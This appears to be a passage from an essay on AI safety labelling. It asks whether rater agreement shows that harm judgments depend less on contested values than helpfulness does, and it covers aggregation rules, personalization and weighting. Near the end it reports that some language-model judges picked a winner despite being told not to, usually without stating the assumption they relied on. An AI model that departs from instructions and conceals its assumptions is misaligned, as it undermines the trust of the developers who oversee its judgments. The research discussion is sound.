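Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 apply six definitions of non-violent crime, including published ones from OpenAI and Meta, to the same conversations. Two sets of labels differed on between 209 and 587 conversations per 1,000, depending on which definitions or human labels they compared. The same model read the same conversations each time, so most of these differences must come from the definitions. Two teams using different definitions can therefore each reach very high internal agreement and still produce quite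 different labels.

Even with the constitutions, the three strongest models disagreed on 191 cases. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample by hand and found that most were ambiguous. The models cited different provisions of the same document, and a person could decide between them only by making an assumption about how suspicious to be of the user. More than 30 of the 191 cases involved role-play aimed at real people, and more than 20 involved a conflict between a rule against slurs and an exception for education.

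Two readers can agree on how likely a user is to mean harm and still disagree about whether to flag that user, because they weigh the possible errors differently. Suppose both think the chance is 30 percent. If the first reader thinks missing a harmful user is four times as bad as wrongly flagging an innocent one, that reader should flag anyone above 20 percent, including this user. If the second thinks the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and that reader should not flag the user. A rule could set the threshold, but its author would need to know how much people mind each kind of error.

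### Whether rules do as much for helpfulness

If written rules create much of the agreement about harm, they should also be able to create agreement about positive qualities. In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 32,459 human preferences about long conversations that mix text and images. They divided helpfulness into nine qualities. Raters judged four of these for each turn, such as whether the pictures fit the text, and five for the whole conversation, such as whether the assistant kept track of the context and recognized the crucial steps.

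Raters also gave a short reason for each score, along with criticisms and suggestions, and quality-control staff checked the work. Chen and colleagues say this structured feedback "substantially enhances annotation reliability". In HelpSteer2, agreement about helpfulness also rose after the researchers clarified the guidelines, added checks and removed outlying ratings. Neither project isolates the effect of rules, but both make it doubtful that rules can produce agreement only about harm.

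Some of the nine qualities are also much narrower than helpfulness. People may agree that a picture is blurred or doesn't match its caption, just as experts on empathy agreed about whether a reply contained advice. A developer who wants one overall verdict still has to combine the nine scores. Two people could agree on every score and still disagree about which conversation is better, because one cares more about clear pictures and the other about complete answers.

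Defenders of the asymmetry claim can point out that a single violation is enough to make a response unsafe, both in *BeaverTails* and in the rule lists that Oesterling and colleagues fitted. Helpfulness is seldom all-or-nothing in this way, since a response with one small fault may still be very useful.

But this difference depends partly on what the researchers chose to ask, since they could also give raters a checklist of serious faults in helpfulness. High agreement on a checklist is evidence that it is easy to apply, but doesn't show that what it measures involves fewer contested values.

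### Agreement without a rule

Agreement is more informative when nobody has told raters what to think, but it still depends on who the raters are. Wang and colleagues describe an image whose prompt invoked the n-word. Every Black rater labeled the image safe, and every other rater labeled it unsafe. If the researchers had recruited no Black raters, agreement would have been perfect, and by premise 3 they would have concluded that the label didn't depend on contested values.

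People can also agree because they share a knowledge of social conventions and of what others tend to think. Someone who isn't bothered by swearing may still know that many people are, and label it accordingly. Rastogi and colleagues found smaller group differences when people judged on behalf of others. The agreement scores that Wang and colleagues publish for DIVE fit this finding, since they are higher for harm to others (0.658) than for harm to oneself (0.568), although their text says the reverse.

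Research on crime appears to show deeper agreement about right and wrong. For *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban asked people to rank short descriptions of wrongdoing by how much punishment each deserved. People with different backgrounds put the core cases, which involved violence, theft and deception, in nearly the same order. They agreed less about other offenses, such as those involving drugs or prostitution.

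The pattern resembles Popper's expectation about the worst evils, and it is probably the best evidence for shared judgments of harm. It also suggests why crimes are easier to rank than chatbot responses. When a list runs from trivial offenses to murder, people can agree on most of the order without making close calls, but two answers to the same question are usually much more alike.

Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman replied to this line of research in *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism*. They cited studies that found deep disagreement about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are, and argued that such judgments depend on social norms. A written scenario can also settle facts that people would otherwise dispute. If it states that a man knowingly took someone else's radio, readers don't have to decide whether he was stealing or collecting a debt. Raters of AI output aren't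 told whether a question about locks came from a burglar or a tenant.

People who agree that harming others is wrong can still disagree about who is likely to be harmed. The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues argue that much political disagreement about morality comes from different assumptions about who is vulnerable. Two raters might share a rule against mocking vulnerable people, yet label a joke about police officers differently because only one sees the police as vulnerable.

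The ratings of harm to others in DIVE may contain a similar difference. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters gave an average of 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others. Black raters gave 1.09 and 1.23, a much smaller gap. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether the groups had different people in mind as "others" or made different guesses about the same people.

Agreement about general principles extends beyond what is wrong to what is good. *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), by the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi, compared the importance that people in many countries gave to different values. Benevolence, independence of thought and action, and concern for the welfare of all people usually ranked near the top, while power and tradition usually ranked near the bottom. If broad agreement shows that a judgment doesn't depend on contested values, then the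 same should be true of many judgments about what is good.

People may agree about both harm and benefit in the abstract and disagree about both in particular cases. Agreeing that benevolence is important doesn't help anyone decide which of two answers is kinder, just as agreeing that theft is wrong doesn't help them decide whether downloading an out-of-print book is theft. To compare harm and benefit fairly, researchers would have to ask about both at the same level of generality.

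### What remains of premise 3

Defenders' best reply is that premise 3 concerns contested values, and shared values aren't contested. They can accept that judgments of harm depend on values. If people with very different outlooks all condemn torture, their judgment depends entirely on values, but not on the ones that divide them. Agreement is direct evidence of that, and defenders may add that it is better evidence than a philosopher's guess about what people have in common.

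This reply supports a narrower version of the premise. High agreement is good evidence that a label doesn't depend on values the raters dispute, provided that they give their own views rather than apply a rule, include the people most likely to object, and judge some difficult cases. The evidence covers only the people and cases in the study. It would be stronger if the raters also gave their reasons, since people can agree on a label for conflicting reasons.

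To compare agreement about harm with agreement about helpfulness, mistakes and unclear instructions must also cause about as much disagreement for one as for the other, or researchers must measure and remove their effects. Otherwise, lower agreement about helpfulness could come from vague requests and some raters' preference for short answers.

Seventy people learned to apply the fourteen harm categories in *BeaverTails* in two months. Defenders could also argue that this training worked so well because harm is an easy concept to teach, and that perhaps no amount of training would do the same for helpfulness. The first part is reasonable, because a rule that many people can learn to apply consistently must leave them little to decide. But Ji and colleagues had already decided what to tell the raters about marijuana, protest marches and dog meat, so the raters' agreement doesn't show how much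 contested judgment went into the rule.

Studies in which varied groups of people gave their own views, such as DIVE and Davani and colleagues' work on offensive comments, come closest to the narrower premise. Agreement was low in both, but they favored difficult cases, so this doesn't show that harm in general is contested. It does mean that most of the high agreement about harm comes from studies with written rules, trained raters or few harmful cases, where premise 3 doesn't apply.

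## What the agreement rates imply for writing a definition of harm

Premise 4 of the argument from agreement is that the less something depends on contested values, the less knowledge of values is needed to specify it. Someone who writes a definition of harm, or trains a classifier to apply one, normally checks it against raters' labels, so the rate at which raters agree limits how well any definition can score.

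### The best score a definition could get

Suppose each response really is either safe or unsafe, and each rater independently gives the true label with probability q. Two raters match when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

q² + (1 − q)²

In *BeaverTails*, raters agreed on 81.68 percent of safety labels, which makes q about 0.90. They agreed on 60.91 percent of harmlessness comparisons and 62.39 percent of helpfulness comparisons, which makes q about 0.73 and 0.75 respectively. Even a definition that always gave the true label would match a single rater on only about 90 percent of safety labels and 73 percent of harmlessness comparisons.

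A fairly good definition can therefore score poorly. If a definition matched one rater on 65 percent of harmlessness comparisons, it would be right about 82 percent of the time. Developers can raise the highest score a definition can reach by checking it against several raters instead of one. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three raters would give the true safety label 97 percent of the time.

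This gives premise 4 some support. One rater's safety label would be about as reliable as the majority vote of five raters on a helpfulness comparison, so a developer could learn where harm begins from fewer people. But matching that reliability on a harmlessness comparison would take about seven raters. The safety label seems to need fewer raters because they answer a yes-or-no question and can consult a written list of harms, not because the question is about harm.

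The calculation also assumes that there is a true label, which is often what people dispute. Suppose there is none, and on every response 90 percent of people hold one view and 10 percent hold the other. Two people would still agree 82 percent of the time, and a definition that always followed the majority view would still match 90 percent of people. But the remaining 10 percent would now be people who disagree with the majority, not raters who made mistakes. Hiring more raters would correct mistakes but wouldn't resolve disagreement, and a developer can't tell from the agreement rate which of the two is present.

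If there is no true label, a definition could match at most 90 percent of people's safety labels. Some responses divide people more than others, which lowers that ceiling. Suppose people were unanimous about 63 percent of responses and evenly split on the rest. Two people would still agree 82 percent of the time, but a definition could match only half the labels on the split responses, and so only 82 percent overall. Depending on how the disagreement is spread, the ceiling lies between 82 and 90 percent for the safety labels and between 61 and 73 percent for the harmlessness comparisons.

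### Slips and settled opinions

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated such ceilings for real datasets after trying to separate people's settled opinions from their slips. In the largest dataset, between four and ten people labeled each of 1.8 million online comments as toxic or not. The dataset also included about 100,000 labels from people who saw the same comment more than once. If someone departs from their usual label with probability p, two of their labels for one comment will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). On one group of divisive comments, people contradicted themselves 29 percent of the time, so about 18 percent of their labels were probably not the ones they would usually give.

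The researchers subtracted these estimated slips and scored an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's label. They used ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier is perfect by the usual test, which compares it with majority labels, but it scored 0.73 against individuals' settled opinions. It caught only 49 percent of the judgments that a comment was toxic, missing those from people who found a comment toxic when most others didn't.

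A real classifier scored 0.97 against majority labels, the usual test, and 0.73 against individual annotators' labels, so it had almost reached the ceiling. Its developers could have kept raising the first score without satisfying noticeably more people.

The 0.73 ceiling is probably somewhat low. When Gordon and colleagues checked their method on 577 comments that people had labeled at least three times, it closed only about a third of the gap between the raw labels and people's usual ones. A second way of estimating slips put the ceiling at 0.81. Settled opinions also don't always reflect people's values, since someone who has misunderstood the instructions may misunderstand them every time.

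### Shared knowledge can still be extensive

Gordon and colleagues also applied the method to identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, for instance whether "java" means coffee or the programming language. The ceiling for this task was 99.7 percent accuracy, compared with 79.5 percent for rating adult content on web pages.

If "value knowledge" behaves like other knowledge, the word task is a counterexample to premise 4. People hardly ever disagree about what "java" means because they all know a lot about coffee, software and English, and anyone writing rules for it would need to know the same things. People may likewise agree that a reply is cruel because they each have decades of experience of what hurts others. Their agreement would make this knowledge easy to find, but there could still be a lot of it to write down.

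Defenders can answer that nobody has to write a definition of harm, because a developer can train a classifier on labels instead. If people agree, almost anyone can supply those labels. This makes premise 4 more believable for classifiers than for written definitions. But the classifier has to learn everything the raters know, and it may fail on cases unlike those in its training data. Developers can use the same method for any kind of helpfulness that people agree about, such as whether a reply contains practical advice.

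### How to combine conflicting labels

Developers need a rule for combining ratings whenever raters disagree, which may be most of the time. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports how 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated AI responses to prompts about gender. Each response had about three raters, who used five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Raters of the same response gave different ratings in 85 percent of cases, compared with the 96 percent expected if three people chose at random. The share was highest for helpfulness, at 86.2 percent, but toxicity was nearly as divisive, since no quality was below 84.5 percent.

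An item's label can depend on which rule is used. The table shows how often a panel of five randomly chosen people would label an item unsafe.

| People who call the item unsafe | If any of the five says so | If a majority says so | If all five say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | over 99% | 84% | 17% |
| 90% | over 99% | 99% | 59% |

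If 30 percent of people call an item unsafe, the panel will label it unsafe 83 percent of the time under the "any rater" rule, 16 percent under majority vote and 0.2 percent under unanimity. These differences come entirely from the rule. A developer who thinks a missed harm is far worse than a needlessly blocked response has a reason to prefer the first rule, and one who worries more about censorship has a reason to prefer the last. Majority vote isn't neutral either, because it treats the two errors as equally bad and gives someone who is the subject of a joke the same say as everyone else.

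Even with a larger panel, the label depends on how the ratings are combined. With twenty raters, an item that 10 percent of people object to has an 88 percent chance of being labeled unsafe under the "any rater" rule and almost no chance under majority vote.

Researchers sometimes record a person's verdict as "unsafe" if they answer yes to any question, before combining different people's verdicts. The *DICES Dataset* did this with five questions, which were headings for 16 narrower ones in one part of the data and 24 in the other. If a rater had a 3 percent chance of saying yes to each narrower question, independently of the others, they would reach an "unsafe" verdict 39 percent of the time with 16 questions and 52 percent of the time with 24. Real answers aren't independent, so the effect would be smaller, but adding questions still makes the definition stricter.

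*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* argues that designers have to decide whose views to include (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation), because society has no single aggregate ethical view for them to discover. Standing gets little attention in safety research. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* found only eight datasets that report both the demographics and the geography of their raters. Yet in their simulation, Rastogi and colleagues found that the choice of raters alone can reverse some verdicts.

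Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2024), in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, tested existing methods for aggregating safety labels from demographically diverse raters. The labels contradicted each other, and the methods didn't remove the contradictions. The methods also erased differences between people who share a combination of characteristics, such as race and gender. Yang and colleagues suggest borrowing measures of social welfare from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, to see how much worse minorities fare.

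Majority vote can create contradictions even when each rater is consistent. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C from most to least harmful. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three think A is worse than B, two think B is worse than C, and two think C is worse than A. No definition that gives each response a harm score can reproduce all three majority judgments.

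The rule for handling ratings also affects the finished system. Ali and colleagues trained language models on toxicity ratings handled in five ways: keeping every rating, taking the majority, averaging, using only the first rater, or using only unanimous items. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than majority vote did, though some of this advantage may come from having more ratings to train on. The researchers measured toxicity with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which matched human experts 85 percent of the time, so these results depend on that model's judgments of toxicity.

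### Defining only the harms that nearly everyone recognizes

A developer could avoid much of this by defining harm narrowly, as whatever nearly everyone calls harmful, and stating what the definition leaves out. This is close to Popper's advice to start with the worst evils, and to Askell and colleagues' suggestion that a system should always avoid some things that most people consider very bad. The developer could then enforce the definition strictly, because few people would object to any verdict. Almost any aggregation rule would also give the same labels, as long as agreement was close enough to unanimous. The case for this approach is strong for requests such as help with trafficking children.

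A definition limited to unanimous cases can leave out much of what most raters consider harmful. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of about 24,000 tweets in which raters agreed 92 percent of the time. A majority called 5 percent of the tweets hate speech, but the raters were unanimous on only 1.3 percent, so the definition would leave out about three quarters of what most raters considered hate speech. The share left out is sometimes smaller. In the full collection of images from which Rastogi and colleagues chose theirs, trained raters who shared a policy were unanimous on 83 percent of the images that most of them called unsafe, though many of these were blatant violations.

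A narrow definition can also look better than it is. If developers remove disputed items from their test data, the score goes up, but users will still send disputed requests. Li and colleagues argue that safety datasets contain too many clear-cut cases and too few ambiguous ones, where systems are most likely to fail. Stating what the definition doesn't cover helps only if someone then decides how the system should handle those cases. Otherwise the system will treat an uncovered response as permitted, even though some people find it harmful.

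### Grading or personalizing harm

A developer could keep disputed cases and record how harmful people think they are, or who thinks so. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) call this general approach perspectivism and oppose the usual practice of removing disagreement by majority vote. With graded scores, a toy company can set a lower limit than a company that makes software for crime novelists. Graded scores may also be more useful in training. Ali and colleagues achieved about 22 percent more toxicity reduction with five-point ratings than with yes-or-no ones.

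Personalization goes further by predicting particular people's judgments. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to predict how each rater in a toxicity dataset would label a new comment. A moderator specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, and the system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Its predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

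Eighteen moderators of online communities used the system to choose juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default, and this changed 14 percent of the verdicts. The moderators still had to decide who should sit on a jury, but anyone can inspect and dispute that decision, which is difficult when it is hidden in a company's hiring records.

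Even when harm is scored on a scale, someone must still choose a threshold. Gordon and colleagues point out that a model could predict perfectly how many people would object to a video, and YouTube would still have to decide whether the video can earn money. People may also use the scale differently, so a "3" from one demographic group may not mean the same as a "3" from another. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* therefore proposes ways to measure how well each group's ratings track the severity of a violation.

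Personalization requires data about individuals, and data about their demographic groups is a poor substitute. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within groups and found that alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. A definition for all conservatives would face much the same disagreement as a definition for everyone. Li and colleagues found that even with individual data, personalized predictions of harm ratings left considerable room for improvement.

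A more serious problem with personalization is that a response can harm people other than the user. Users can reasonably decide how much swearing they want to read. But a man who sees nothing wrong with tracking his former wife's phone shouldn't get instructions just because his own definition of harm allows it. Personalization works best for harms that fall on the user, such as offense, and fails where the user's views conflict with someone else's safety.

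### Letting an authority decide

For harms to other people, a developer may prefer to have an authority write a rule, as in prescriptive annotation. The authority could be a company's safety team, a regulator or a citizens' assembly. Under a written rule, similar cases get the same treatment, and people can read the rule, criticize it and appeal its results. Experts may also know things that ordinary raters don't, such as which chemicals are dangerous together. Somebody has to choose how to aggregate ratings and where to set the threshold anyway, so it may be better for an identifiable body to do so openly.

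Experts don't always agree, however. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which expert moderators of a Reddit forum disagreed about 29 percent of removed posts. They also cite a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. Berlin and Swanda's success with definitions hundreds of lines long suggests that more detail can help, but the authority then has to settle hundreds of questions.

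People may also reject the authority's answers. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compares labels from trust-and-safety experts and more than 100 crowdworkers for 350 chatbot conversations. It links their disagreements to the structure and content of the conversations and to the reasons behind the ratings. It also proposes alternatives to treating the experts' labels as the truth. Ali and colleagues object that methods such as Constitutional AI, which fix principles in advance, bypass disagreement and risk imposing a narrow set of values.

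A classifier can match an authority's labels almost perfectly while many of the people it affects disagree with it. That would only weakly support premise 4. The developer needed to know less about other people's values only because the authority had decided that its own judgment would count, and an authority could decide the same for helpfulness. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a safety rule restricts, who set it and whether it suppresses some groups' views more than others'. It adds that when the stakes are high, both the rule and the aggregation method may need public participation or institutional backing, since accurate predictions don't show that either is fair.

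### When harm and helpfulness conflict

Even a definition of harm that everyone accepted wouldn't determine how an assistant should act when the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan et al.) examines what happens when a set of criteria has no rule for such conflicts. In its simplest example, a user asks for directions to a campus. One answer describes two ways to get there and mentions the cost, and the other recommends one in a few words. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the criteria about content carry 70 percent of the weight, but loses by the same margin if that weight goes to the criteria about choosing one option and keeping it short.

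Raters sometimes disagree about which response is better because they score the criteria differently. This is why the rule that Pan and colleagues tested on MultiPref contradicted 28.8 percent of raters' overall choices when it used other people's scores, but only 0.6 percent when it used their own. Clearer definitions of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness might narrow that gap, but they wouldn't determine how much each criterion should count. Pan and colleagues found 73 pairs of responses on which all four raters gave the same verdict on every criterion. In 23 of these, the criteria favored different responses, so the overall winner still depended on how the criteria were weighted. These conflicts may not all involve harm, but a conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness would depend on the weights in the same way.

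If developers don't state the weights, an AI judge may supply its own. Pan and colleagues gave six language models the exact results for two responses on five criteria and told them not to pick a winner if the results conflicted. They also forbade counting which response had won on more criteria. The models still picked a winner in 9 to 81 percent of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model made the same choice after the researchers swapped the order of the responses, it had chosen the response that won on more criteria. Models that reasoned before answering almost always followed the rule. But when the instructions didn't say how to handle conflicts, even the strongest model in the study, GPT-6.1-sol, picked a winner in 44 percent of cases, usually without mentioning the assumption this required.

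Counting criteria would be a bad way to weigh harm. If a rubric had three criteria for helpfulness and one for harm, a response that explained how to poison someone could still score highest by being clear, complete and friendly.

Developers could instead learn the weights from people's choices. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 MultiPref raters, using up to four of each person's earlier choices between responses with conflicting scores. For 78 of them, at least one set of weights fitted those choices. But using the weights to decide further conflicts gave the wrong answer in 16 of 106 cases, or 15 percent. People's priorities may change with the subject, or four choices may be too few to reveal them.

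The choices may also come from the wrong situations. In 238 of the comparisons in Petrova and colleagues' data, safety favored one model and the other three criteria favored its rival. Safety should decide these cases only if it carries more than half the weight. People named an overall winner in 225 of them, and Pan and colleagues' totals imply that 211 of those winners had lost on safety. This is a sensible way to choose between two chatbots for everyday questions, where the safety differences were probably small, but a developer who used the same weights for questions about nerve agents would be giving safety far too little weight.

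Defenders of the asymmetry claim might prefer a veto, under which an assistant never gives a harmful response, however helpful it is. A veto needs no weights, but it does need a threshold for harm, and the majority's threshold can be very low. Most raters of the DICES conversations called the advice to drink tea for a cough unsafe, so a veto based on their labels would forbid it. The developer could reserve the veto for more serious harms, but to decide how serious, the developer would still have to know how much people lose when an assistant refuses to give them ordinary advice.
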